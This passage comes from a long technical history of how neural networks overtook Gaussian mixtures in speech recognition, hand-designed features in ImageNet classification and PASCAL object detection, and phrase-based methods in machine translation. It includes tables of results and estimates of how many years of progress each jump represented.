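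However, the 27.4% error rate came from a deliberately simple GMM system that processed each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. A much more elaborate GMM system, which adapted to speakers and combined the results of several passes, had an error rate of 18.6% after training on 2,000 hours of speech. The network therefore only matched the best version of the old method, but it did so in one pass and with less than a sixth of the training data.

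### Four groups report together

In 2012 researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published their shared view of the new method in the paper by Hinton and colleagues cited above. They compared networks with GMM systems on five tasks, with two test sets for Switchboard. The figures are word error rates except for Bing, where they are the percentage of queries with any mistake.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Network | GMM system | Relative reduction |
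|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 32% |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | 16.0% (more data) | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 7% |

The networks did better in every comparison, but by very different margins. The gain was smallest over IBM's broadcast-news system, which already adapted to each speaker, and the network received the same adapted features. Google's YouTube system also used speaker adaptation. This fits the evidence from Switchboard that a network gains most over a simple GMM system, because it learns some of what speech groups had added by hand. The amount of training speech doesn't explain the differences, since one of the larger gains came from only 24 hours.

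Only after neural networks replaced Gaussian mixtures did researchers find that some of the older engineering was no longer necessary. The standard features had suited Gaussian mixtures because the numbers in them were roughly independent of one another. Networks did not need this independence, and on TIMIT their error was 1.7 points lower with a less processed description of the sound. By 2013, Deng and colleagues had also reported that adapting to individual speakers helped networks surprisingly little.

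### How large was the jump?

In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) called his own result on Switchboard "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in speech recognition. By then the error reduction relative to the conventional GMM baseline had grown to over 40%. Whether the 2011 result was also worth many years of progress at the earlier rate depends on which earlier results one counts.

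Extending the early trend in a straight line does not give a sensible forecast for 2011. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports word error rates of 43% in 1995 and 19.3% in an evaluation in 2000. At that pace, nearly five points a year, the error rate would have reached zero around 2004. It would have fallen from 19.3% to the network's 16.1% in eight months, but that took eleven years, so by this measure the network arrived about ten years late.

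The elaborate GMM system trained on 2,000 hours had an error rate of 17.1% on the 2000 test. If it represents the best of the old method in 2010, the error rate had fallen only 2.2 points in ten years. At that rate, the network's one-point lead equals four and a half years of progress. One year had passed since 2010, so the network was about three and a half years ahead of the trend. Using its full 7.5-point lead over the simple GMM system would give a misleading figure of more than thirty years, because that measures progress from a simplified system against a trend set by the best ones.

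A jump of a few years is probably the most reasonable estimate, but the series is too patchy to give any confidence in it. The 1995 figure comes from a different test, the date of the 17.1% system is an assumption, and the amount of training data changed. A proper estimate would need the best result on the same recordings for each year between 2000 and 2011.

The change in pace after 2011 is easier to see. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* reports an error rate of 8.0%, and *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and Rennie, 2016) reports 6.6%. From 2011 to 2016 the error rate fell by about 16% a year, similar to the 15% a year of the late 1990s and far faster than the roughly 1% a year that the assumed 2010 figure implies for the decade between. Better language models also contributed, so the improvement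 was not due only to the networks that score sounds. Someone watching only the record in 2011 would have seen a modest improvement and missed that progress was about to speed up again.

### Into products

The adoption of neural networks in speech recognition can be traced through a few people. According to *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016), Deng invited Hinton to Microsoft in the summer of 2009. Dahl's internship followed. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) describes how Yu presented the Bing results at Microsoft's laboratory in Asia in October 2010, interested Frank Seide in them, and began working with him on larger datasets. The methods also spread to other companies. Google based its first network for voice input loosely on one of the TIMIT networks, and IBM's pretraining was similar to that of the Bing system.

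Microsoft announced in June 2012 that it was putting the new recogniser into its Audio Video Indexing Service, which makes recordings searchable. Knies called this the first commercial release of its kind. Peter Lee, a head of Microsoft Research, later told Parloff that the company had introduced the technology in 2011, but the announcement is probably more reliable because it was made at the time. Google followed with Jelly Bean, a release of its Android phone software. In August, Vanhoucke (2012) wrote in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* that anyone speaking to a phone running Jelly Bean was probably talking to a neural network.

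Deep learning speech recognition was first used in a product about two and a half years after the TIMIT result and ten months after the Switchboard paper. The gains in products were smaller than the best benchmark result. Microsoft's tests showed 10 to 20% fewer errors than the best GMM systems, and Google reported a reduction of over 20%. ETCentric's *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms* (2013) quotes Vanhoucke as saying it had come as a surprise "that we could do so much better by just changing the model".

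The companies could switch at little cost because they kept their decoders and language models, used their old recognisers to label training data for the new ones, and already had plenty of recordings from people using their services. Training the Bing network took about four days on one graphics processor, compared with around four months on an ordinary processor, so a group could test the idea without a large budget or permission to reorganise.

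The network also had to run fast enough for a live service. A GMM system can skip most of its Gaussians for any given slice of audio, but a network uses nearly all its weights every time. One network initially took 1.6 seconds to process each second of speech. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds, without losing accuracy, by storing each weight in 8 bits and using fast instructions that standard processors already had.

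Adoption was slower where the switch required more than a new component. Google's voicemail transcription had used Gaussian mixtures since its launch in 2009, and the company announced a neural replacement only in 2015, three years after Jelly Bean. Beaufays (2015) explains in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* that her team rebuilt the system from scratch. They needed new voicemail data to retrain the language model as well, and could not reuse the old transcripts, which were full of recognition errors. They asked users to donate messages, then repeatedly retrained the models and transcribed the messages again. The new system made roughly half as many errors as the old one, so the delay was not due to a lack of benefit.

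The new method also made some of the established speech groups' experience less valuable. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* notes that by 2015 many groups could easily reach word error rates of 12 to 14% on Switchboard with much simpler systems than before. IBM's 8.0% was harder to match, and its researchers still found it useful to start from a strong GMM system, which supplied accurate labels for training the networks.

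## Image recognition: ImageNet and object detection, 2010 to 2015

In image recognition, a neural network replaced nearly every step between the photograph and the answer, whereas speech groups had replaced only one part of their recognisers. It did so at the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a public contest in which all the teams had the same training pictures and the organisers withheld the test labels. The result was therefore harder to dispute than Microsoft's results on its own recordings. Some vision researchers still wanted a second test, on finding objects within a picture, before they accepted that the method was generally better. About a year later, the laboratory of one of these sceptics produced the result they wanted.

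### A large dataset and a contest

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li set out to build ImageNet, a collection of photographs of every kind of object that people commonly see. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Understanding AI reports that she and her student Jia Deng first planned to hire undergraduates to choose and label the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They finished in about two years by using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so much data, and in 2009 a conference accepted the ImageNet paper only as a poster.

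To attract interest, Li turned part of the collection into an annual contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) tell its history in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The contest began in 2010 with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. That year PASCAL VOC, an older contest on which it was partly modelled, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images.

Each ImageNet photograph has a single label, even if it shows several things. A program may therefore name five categories, and its top-5 error is the percentage of photographs for which none of the five matches the label. Guessing at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

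### How the older systems worked

In the leading systems of 2010 and 2011, only the last step learned from the labels. A typical system worked as follows:

1. It took many small overlapping patches from the photograph and described each one with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). SIFT divides a patch into a four-by-four grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square, which gives 128 numbers. Researchers had designed it so that small shifts and changes in lighting barely alter them.
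2. It combined the thousands of patch descriptions into one list of fixed length, often with a method called the Fisher vector.
3. It gave this list to a linear SVM for each category, which multiplied every number by a learned weight and added the results. The five categories with the highest totals were the system's guesses.

The second step needs more explanation. An older approach was to sort patches into a few thousand types and count how many of each a photograph contained. The Fisher vector keeps more information. Researchers first fit a Gaussian mixture, the kind of model that speech recognisers used, to patches from many photographs, so that each Gaussian represents a common type of patch. For a new photograph, they then measure how its patches differ from the centre of each Gaussian k:

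gₖ = (1 / (N√wₖ)) Σ γᵢₖ (xᵢ − μₖ) / σₖ

where N is the number of patches, xᵢ is the description of patch i, and γᵢₖ is the probability that it came from Gaussian k, which has weight wₖ, centre μₖ and width σₖ. Take just one of the numbers in the description, and suppose that wₖ is 0.25, μₖ is 2 and σₖ is 1. A photograph has four patches, and two of them certainly belong to this Gaussian, with values of 2.5 and 3.5. Then gₖ = (0.5 + 1.5) / (4 × 0.5) = 1. A count would record only that there are two such patches, whereas the Fisher vector also records that their values are higher than usual for the type. A similar formula covers their spread. With 256 Gaussians, and descriptions compressed from 128 numbers to 64, the two formulas give 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers for each photograph.

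Every kernel has an underlying feature map, and this list is one written out in full. The SVM therefore did not need a table of similarities between all pairs of examples, which would have had 1.44 trillion entries for 1.2 million photographs.

A team led by the company NEC won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%. It used SIFT together with a second hand-designed feature, and combined the patches in a different way. Xerox's European research centre came second with Fisher vectors, at 33.6%. It won in 2011 with 25.8%, after finding a way to compress much longer vectors. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms. "If ImageNet was a bet, it was time to start wondering if we'd lost," she wrote in a memoir quoted by Understanding AI.

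### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students in Toronto, entered the 2012 contest with the convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its input was the raw pixels of a photograph, 224 by 224 with three colour values each. Apart from resizing and cropping the photographs, the only preprocessing was to subtract the average value of each pixel. The network had eight layers of weights:

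| Layer | Filters or units | Inputs to each | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 | 11 × 11 pixels in 3 colours | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 5 × 5 positions from 48 filters | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 positions from 256 filters | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 positions from 192 filters | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 | 3 × 3 positions from 192 filters | 442,000 |
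| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 million |

A filter is one of a convolutional layer's sets of shared weights. After layers 1, 2 and 5, the network kept only the largest value in each three-by-three neighbourhood of a filter's outputs, so that the exact position of an object mattered less. The last layer gave each category a score zᵢ, which the softmax function turned into a probability:

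pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three categories would become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the correct label.

Krizhevsky's network had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeCun's network of 1998, which had much the same design. The convolutional layers held less than 4% of the weights, but the network needed these layers. When Krizhevsky's group removed any one of the middle layers, the network's first guess was wrong about two percentage points more often.

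A network of this size can easily memorise its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Each label, chosen from a thousand, carries about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. The group used two main methods to limit memorisation.

The first was to alter the training images. They shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on randomly placed squares of 224 by 224 pixels, half of them mirrored. This gave 2,048 possible versions of each image (32 × 32 positions, each mirrored or not). They also varied the colours to imitate changes in lighting, which lowered the error rate of the network's first guess by more than one percentage point.

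The second remedy was dropout, a recent technique from the same laboratory. For every training image, the program switched off each unit in layers 6 and 7 with probability one half, so no unit could rely on particular other units. When the network classified new photographs, all the units were on, and the program halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps the network needed.

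In a test on a smaller network, rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than the older S-shaped units, and the group thought it could not have experimented with such large networks without them. They trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, sold mainly for video games. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the units on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Ninety passes through the training images took five to six days. Other groups had already trained networks on graphics processors, as Cireşan's had for handwritten digits, but not for a contest this important to vision researchers.

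The group did not use unsupervised pretraining, although they expected it to help. They left it out to keep the experiments simple.

### A lead of ten points

One network of this type had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five lowered the error to 16.4%, the official result for entries trained only on the contest's images. Adding two networks pretrained on the whole ImageNet collection lowered it to 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo group that averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2%.

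On the contest's 100,000 test images, AlexNet's official entry made almost 10,000 fewer errors than the runner-up. The pretrained network of 2006 had made fifteen fewer errors than the best comparable SVM on MNIST. AlexNet's lead also held on a different set of categories. On an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, a slightly deeper version of the network had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published method.

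| Year | Winner | Method | Lowest top-5 error | Teams using deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features and SVM | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | Xerox | Fisher vectors and SVM | 25.8% | None |
| 2012 | Toronto | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) | 1 of 6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several averaged convolutional networks | 11.7% (11.2% with extra data) | The vast majority |
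| 2014 | Google | GoogLeNet, a deeper and wider network | 6.7% | Almost all |
| 2015 | Microsoft | ResNet, with up to 152 layers | 3.57% | No count |

The last column follows Russakovsky and colleagues, who wrote that large deep networks entered the contest in 2012 and gave only rough descriptions for the next two years. Other teams caught up quickly. Eighteen teams entered the classification task in 2013, and nine of them beat AlexNet's error of 16.4%, including some that had lost to it in 2012. A team from Oxford cut its error from 27.0% with Fisher vectors to 15.2% in 2013, and came second in 2014 with a network whose error was 7.3%. The University of Amsterdam's error fell from 29.6% to 14.3% in one year. The Tokyo group was slower, with 24.4% in 2013 and 18.3% in 2014.

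Competitors thus took about a year to adopt the method. Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their code, and a suitable graphics card was cheap, so any group could try the method before the next contest. *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, which applies Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions to the field, describes vision researchers as eager to accept the new models. This description seems to fit the contest entrants better than it fits everyone who heard the 2012 result, since entrants had an obvious reason to copy the winner.

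Deeper networks soon ran into the training problems that had held back plain networks on digits. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, addressed these problems by adding the input x of each block of layers to the layers' output F(x). The block then computes y = x + F(x), so its layers only have to learn the difference between its input and its output. During backpropagation, the error signal can pass through the x term unchanged, however little the layers in F have learned. Several of these networks combined achieved the winning error of 3.57% in 2015. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification task.

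By then the contest had little room for further improvement. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people who tried the task without training typically failed on 19% of images, while the better of two trained annotators in Russakovsky's study failed on 5.1%. AlexNet outperformed the untrained people in 2012, and ResNet the trained annotator in 2015. Both human samples are small, and most people never learn to tell apart many of the categories, such as breeds of dog.

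### How many years of progress was AlexNet?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures how abrupt the improvement in the contest was. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and at that pace it would have reached 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7 points lower than that, equal to about three more years of progress at the same pace.

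The answer depends on which quantity we assume improves steadily. Going from 50% to 49% error is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%, so a straight line through the raw error rate is not very plausible. We could instead assume that the error rate falls by a fixed proportion each year, so that its logarithm follows a straight line. Or we could fit the line to its reciprocal, which is the number of images a program classifies per error. The formula for the jump is the same in each case.

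| Quantity | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 9.4 / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.654 / 0.128 − 1 = 4.1 years |
| Images per error | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 2.22 / 0.33 − 1 = 5.7 years |

All three are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity. But the earlier rate of progress is calculated from only two results, so a small change in either has a large effect. If the 2011 winner had had an error rate of 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the jump in the raw error rate would be almost eight years, and with 24.6% it would be just over one. The organisers had also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests, partly to remove those whose location in a picture was hard to mark, so some of the 2.4-point difference may reflect a change in the test.

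Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 images, which allows a check on a fixed test. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%, a Fisher-vector system published in 2011 had 25.7%, and AlexNet had 17.0%. At the rate of improvement between the first two, AlexNet was about two and a half years ahead of the older methods. But in the 2012 contest, the best of the older methods did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Measured from 28.2% in 2010 to the runner-up's 26.2% in 2012, the older methods improved by only one point a year, and at that rate AlexNet was nearly ten years ahead.

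The data are therefore consistent with either a jump close to the threshold or one of a year or two. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous. Anyone who cites AlexNet as proof that AI progress is discontinuous, or this calculation as proof that it is smooth, is relying mostly on an assumption about how the older methods were improving.

A jump of three to six years' progress is still enough to overturn a field, because research groups have to choose among the methods available at the time. The ten-year threshold is useful for finding rare breaks in the history of technology. In 2012 the three best systems that used the older methods were within one point of each other, and a group that improved on them by the usual amount would still have been seven points behind AlexNet. The new method also improved faster, with the winning error falling by about 40% a year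 from 2012 to 2015, compared with about 9% between 2010 and 2011. The size of the 2012 jump doesn't include this acceleration, and the same was true in speech recognition.

### Doubts at the workshop

Jitendra Malik, a sceptic at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled telling Hinton that he would have to produce results on the realistic datasets that vision researchers used. They regarded MNIST and CIFAR, the small datasets Hinton's students usually worked on, as toys. Malik, who described the conversation in an introduction to a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM, liked to think that it helped inspire AlexNet.

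His request was reasonable. The best results had been on digits, where hand-designed methods were nearly as good, and nobody had shown that those results would carry over to photographs of ordinary scenes. Hinton's group could also meet the request. Vision researchers had created ImageNet, and the older methods had a two-year head start on it.

Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 at a workshop in Florence. Li attended and was astonished, having thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". According to Metz's book, LeCun stood up after the talk and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision. The researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed remembered leading figures in the room objecting that the method wouldn't work for recognising objects under other conditions. One asked whether the network's answer would stay the same if the image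 moved. Krizhevsky did not seem to understand the question, and LeCun answered for him. The researcher's numbers are not quite right, so other details of his account may also be inexact.

Malik, who was also there, remembered three doubts:

- The network might succeed only at labelling whole images, and not at tasks such as locating objects.
- The result might be fragile, so that other groups could not reproduce it.
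- Gradient descent finds only local minima, and nothing guaranteed that these would be good ones.

Half of the teams in the 2013 contest did better than AlexNet, which answered the second doubt. No one fully answered the third with theory. Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing proof, but that students and company employees had learned to make the training work in many settings.

The first doubt took longer to resolve. AlexNet had already won a second task in 2012, which required a program to name one object and draw a box around it, with an error of 34.2% compared with 50.0% for the runner-up. But ImageNet photographs tend to show one main object in the middle, while a street scene might have a dozen partly hidden ones. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, wrote that the central question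 in the workshop debate was how far the ImageNet result would carry over to detecting objects in PASCAL VOC.

### Deformable parts and a stalled benchmark

In object detection, a program must find every instance of every category in a picture and draw a box around each. To count as correct in PASCAL VOC, a box must overlap the true one by at least half, where the overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, a box of 20 by 20 pixels that contains an object of 10 by 10 has an overlap of 100 / 400 = 0.25, so it counts as a mistake.

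The score is mean average precision. For each category, the program ranks its boxes by confidence. The average precision is high if most boxes near the top of the ranking are correct and the full ranking covers most of the objects. The final score is the mean over all 20 categories, and 100% is perfect.

The standard method was the deformable part model. It represented a category by a coarse template for the whole object and finer templates for its parts, all defined on hand-designed features similar to SIFT. A program moved these templates across the picture at many sizes. At each position, it added up how well the templates matched and subtracted a penalty for every part that was out of place. The penalties let one model cover objects whose parts vary in position. Suppose the template for a whole bicycle scores 5 and the templates for its two wheels score 3 each, but one wheel is slightly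 too far forward and incurs a penalty of 1. The total is 5 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 10, and the program reports a bicycle if this is above a learned threshold.

The best PASCAL VOC scores came from increasingly elaborate combinations of this method with others. According to slides from a University of Washington course, they rose from 17% in 2007 to 23%, 28%, 37% and 41% in the next four years, then stayed at 41% in 2012. Girshick and colleagues wrote that recent gains had come mainly from combining systems and making small changes to successful methods.

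Neural networks did not solve object detection at the first attempt. Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google trained one to predict the position of objects directly, and it scored 30.5% on the PASCAL VOC images of 2007. A deformable part model scored 33.7% on the same images. The Amsterdam team won the first ImageNet detection contest, in 2013, with 22.6%. Its system used hand-designed colour features to find objects and a neural network only to adjust the scores. Most of the other leading entries used convolutional networks more fully and did worse, including one from Toronto that scored 11.5%. The sceptics had therefore identified a real difficulty, though they were wrong to doubt that researchers could overcome it.

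### R-CNN

Ross Girshick, who had helped develop deformable part models, worked with Malik and two others at Berkeley on a different approach. They faced two obstacles. The upper layers of a network like AlexNet respond to large areas of the picture, which makes it hard to tell exactly where an object is, and PASCAL VOC had far too few labelled images to train the network's 60 million weights.

Their solution to the first problem was to let an existing vision algorithm suggest where to look. They called the system R-CNN, for "regions with CNN features" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). It processed a picture in five steps:

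1. An algorithm called selective search proposed about 2,000 regions that might contain an object of some kind.
2. The program stretched or squeezed each region, with a little of its surroundings, into a square of 227 by 227 pixels.
3. A network with AlexNet's design turned each square into 4,096 numbers, the output of its last hidden layer.
4. A linear SVM for each category scored these numbers.
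5. Where two boxes for the same category overlapped too much, the program kept the one with the higher score. A simple regression then corrected the edges of the remaining boxes.

They dealt with the shortage of labels by training the network twice. It first learned to classify the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which have no boxes. They then replaced its last layer, which had 1,000 outputs for the ImageNet categories, with one that had 21, for the 20 PASCAL categories and the background. They continued training on regions from PASCAL pictures, with a learning rate ten times lower to preserve what the network had already learned. Unlike the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006, this pretraining used labels.

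The results on the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC were:

| System | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.4% |
| Amsterdam system: selective search, SIFT-type features, kernel SVM | 35.1% |
| Best earlier system: part models with segmentation and context | 40.4% |
| R-CNN without edge correction | 50.2% |
| R-CNN | 53.7% |

The comparison with the Amsterdam system is the most informative, because both used the same algorithm to propose regions. R-CNN replaced hand-designed features with learned ones and a kernel SVM with a simpler linear one, and it scored 15 points higher even before correcting its boxes. It described each region with about 4,000 numbers, while the Amsterdam system used 360,000. R-CNN still took 13 seconds to process a picture on a graphics processor, mostly to compute the features, so it was far too slow for live video.

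R-CNN kept more of the older methods than AlexNet had. It used selective search and bounding-box correction, which vision researchers had developed, and an SVM still made the final classification. In 2017 Malik described R-CNN as a modification of AlexNet that used ideas from computer vision, and cited it as an example of the evidence that had settled the debate within a year or two. The groups that had tried in 2013 to do the whole detection task with a network had done worse.

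Compared with the earlier trend, this decisive result was not especially abrupt. The best PASCAL score rose by 4.8 points a year from 2007 to 2012, so reaching 53% one year later was only 1.5 years ahead of the trend. Progress had begun to slow by 2010, and at the rate of 2 points a year measured from then, the result was five years ahead. The scores come from slightly different sets of images, which adds to the uncertainty. Still, a gain of 12 points was enough to justify changing methods for researchers who had seen no improvement in the record for a year.

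### Features that transferred

The method beat the deformable part model even without the extra training on PASCAL pictures. Girshick and colleagues also tested a network trained only on ImageNet, so only the SVMs learned from PASCAL's labels. With features from the network's first fully connected layer, it scored 46.2% on the 2007 images, a lead of 12.5 points. Training the network further on PASCAL raised the best score to 54.2%, and correcting the edges of the boxes raised it to 58.5%.

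Most of the benefit of the further training came from the fully connected layers. With features from the last convolutional layer alone, the score rose only from 44.2% to 47.3%. Girshick and colleagues inferred that the convolutional layers had learned general features from ImageNet and the later layers adapted them to the task. They also cited work by Jeff Donahue and others at Berkeley, who used AlexNet's features without any further training and got excellent results on recognising scenes and distinguishing closely related types of object.

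These experiments made the 2012 result much more useful to other vision researchers. A group with a few thousand labelled pictures could not have trained a network like AlexNet from random weights, but it could download a trained one and train an SVM on its outputs. It now appeared that one large labelled dataset could serve many tasks, whereas before 2012 deep networks had seemed to need one for each task.

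Better classifiers then led to better detectors. When Girshick and colleagues replaced AlexNet with the 16-layer network that Oxford had entered in the 2014 ImageNet contest, R-CNN's score on the 2007 images rose from 58.5% to 66.0%, although the new network took about seven times longer to process each image.

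## Machine translation: a later overtake led by the incumbents, 2013 to 2017

A translation program has to produce a whole sentence, whose length and word order may differ from the original's. Image classifiers chose one label from a fixed list, and speech recognisers with neural networks still relied on an older decoder to assemble the words. Serious work on purely neural translation began only in 2013, after neural networks had overtaken older methods in speech and image recognition. By 2017 most teams in the field's main contest seem to have switched to neural translation. Established groups led the change, including Google, whose researchers built the neural system that replaced the company's statistical one.

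### Rules, then phrases

Early translation programs relied on handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules. Their worst weakness, according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), was ignoring context. For example, the German word *Schläger* can mean an attacker, a racket or a bat, so a rule that always picks the same meaning will often be wrong.

From about 1990 researchers turned to statistical methods, which learn from parallel texts, such as the debates of the European Parliament in several languages. The usual kind was the phrase-based system, which had three main components:

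- A phrase table listed short sequences of words with their possible translations, and gave each a probability based on how often it occurred in the parallel texts.
- A language model, like the one in a speech recogniser, learned from text in the target language alone which sentences read naturally.
- A reordering model scored changes in word order.

The program searched for the translation t of a sentence s with the highest weighted sum of scores:

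Σ λₘ hₘ(s, t)

where hₘ is the score from component m, often the logarithm of a probability, and λₘ is its weight. Suppose the program is translating *la maison bleue*, and that the weights are 1 for the phrase table, 1 for the language model and 0.5 for reordering. "The house blue" might score −1, −9 and 0, a total of −10. "The blue house" might score −1, −5 and −2, a total of −7, so it wins despite the penalty for changing the word order.

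Sennrich's lecture slides *Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describe the main research trend in statistical translation as feature engineering. Translation researchers were adding hand-designed scores to a weighted sum, much as vision researchers had designed features for a linear SVM.

They usually measured progress with BLEU, which compares a program's output with a human translation:

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

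Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also appear in the human version, and B is a penalty for output that is too short. If the four shares are 70%, 45%, 30% and 20%, and the length is right, the score is 0.37, which researchers write as 37. A good translation that uses different words from the human version gets a low score, so contests also ask people to judge the translations.

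### One vector for a whole sentence

Neural translation was an old idea. Sennrich lists an attempt from 1987 with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. The modern version is the encoder-decoder, which Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, applied to English-French translation at Google. It works as follows:

1. The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time. After each word it computes a new hidden state hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is a list of learned numbers that represents the word.
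2. The state after the last word is a vector v, a list of numbers of fixed length that has to represent the whole sentence.
3. The decoder, a second network, starts from v and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the translation.
4. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder to get probabilities for the next one, and continues until it produces an end marker.

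The probability of a complete translation y is therefore

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In practice the program keeps several partial translations at once and drops the least likely.

During training, the error signal travels back through one step for every word, so it can vanish as it does in a network with many layers. Sutskever and colleagues used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a design from the 1990s that preserves information over many steps. They also found that feeding in the English sentence backwards raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6. They believed this helped because it put the first English words next to the first French ones, giving the network some short connections to learn from.

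The basic encoder-decoder compressed every sentence, whatever its length, into a vector of the same size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, found that its translation quality fell dramatically as sentences grew longer. One test sentence defined a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network translated the first half correctly, but the end of its French translation based the right on the doctor's state of health.

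Sutskever's network had no such difficulty with long sentences. It read the words in reverse and represented each sentence with 8,000 numbers, while Bahdanau's basic encoder had 1,000 hidden units. So a fixed vector could probably handle long sentences, but only with a much larger network.

### Attention

Bahdanau and colleagues removed the single vector. Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions and keeps a separate vector hⱼ for each source word, which describes the word and its surroundings. Before choosing word i of the translation, the decoder computes a weighted average of these vectors:

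cᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(eᵢₖ)

The score eᵢⱼ measures how relevant source word j is to the next word of the translation. A small network, trained together with the rest of the system, computes the score from hⱼ and the decoder's current state. Researchers call this mechanism attention.

Suppose the program is translating "the man slept" into French and has to choose the first word. French has several words for "the", and the right one here is *l'*, because *homme* ("man") begins with a vowel sound. If the scores for the three English words are 2, 1.5 and −1, the weights are 60%, 37% and 3%. Suppose one number in each vector is 1 if the French noun begins with a vowel sound and 0 otherwise. Only the vector for "man" has a 1 there, so the weighted average has 0.6 × 0 + 0.37 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.37 in that position. The decoder can learn to make *l'* more likely when this number is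 higher. A rule that translated "the" the same way before every noun could not do this.

### Parity with a standard system in 2014

Both groups tested their networks on the English-French sentences of WMT 2014, an annual translation contest, and compared them with the same phrase-based baseline.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Basic encoder-decoder, Montreal | 17.8 |
| Encoder-decoder with attention, Montreal, longer training | 28.5 |
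| One reversed LSTM network, Google | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five reversed LSTM networks combined, Google | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based baseline, with Google's networks rescoring its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |
| Best system at WMT 2014 | 37.0 |

Google's five networks beat the standard phrase-based system by 1.5 points but were 2.2 points below the best one. Bahdanau's network slightly beat the baseline, by 36.2 to 35.6, on sentences that contained only words it knew. This test excluded the sentences that were hardest for a network with a 30,000-word vocabulary, although the phrase-based system had the advantage of an extra 418 million words of French text. In 2014, therefore, neural networks had reached parity only with a standard phrase-based system. A follow-up that handled rare words better was perhaps the first to beat the best phrase-based result, by half a point, according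 to Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*.

### The WMT contests of 2015 to 2017

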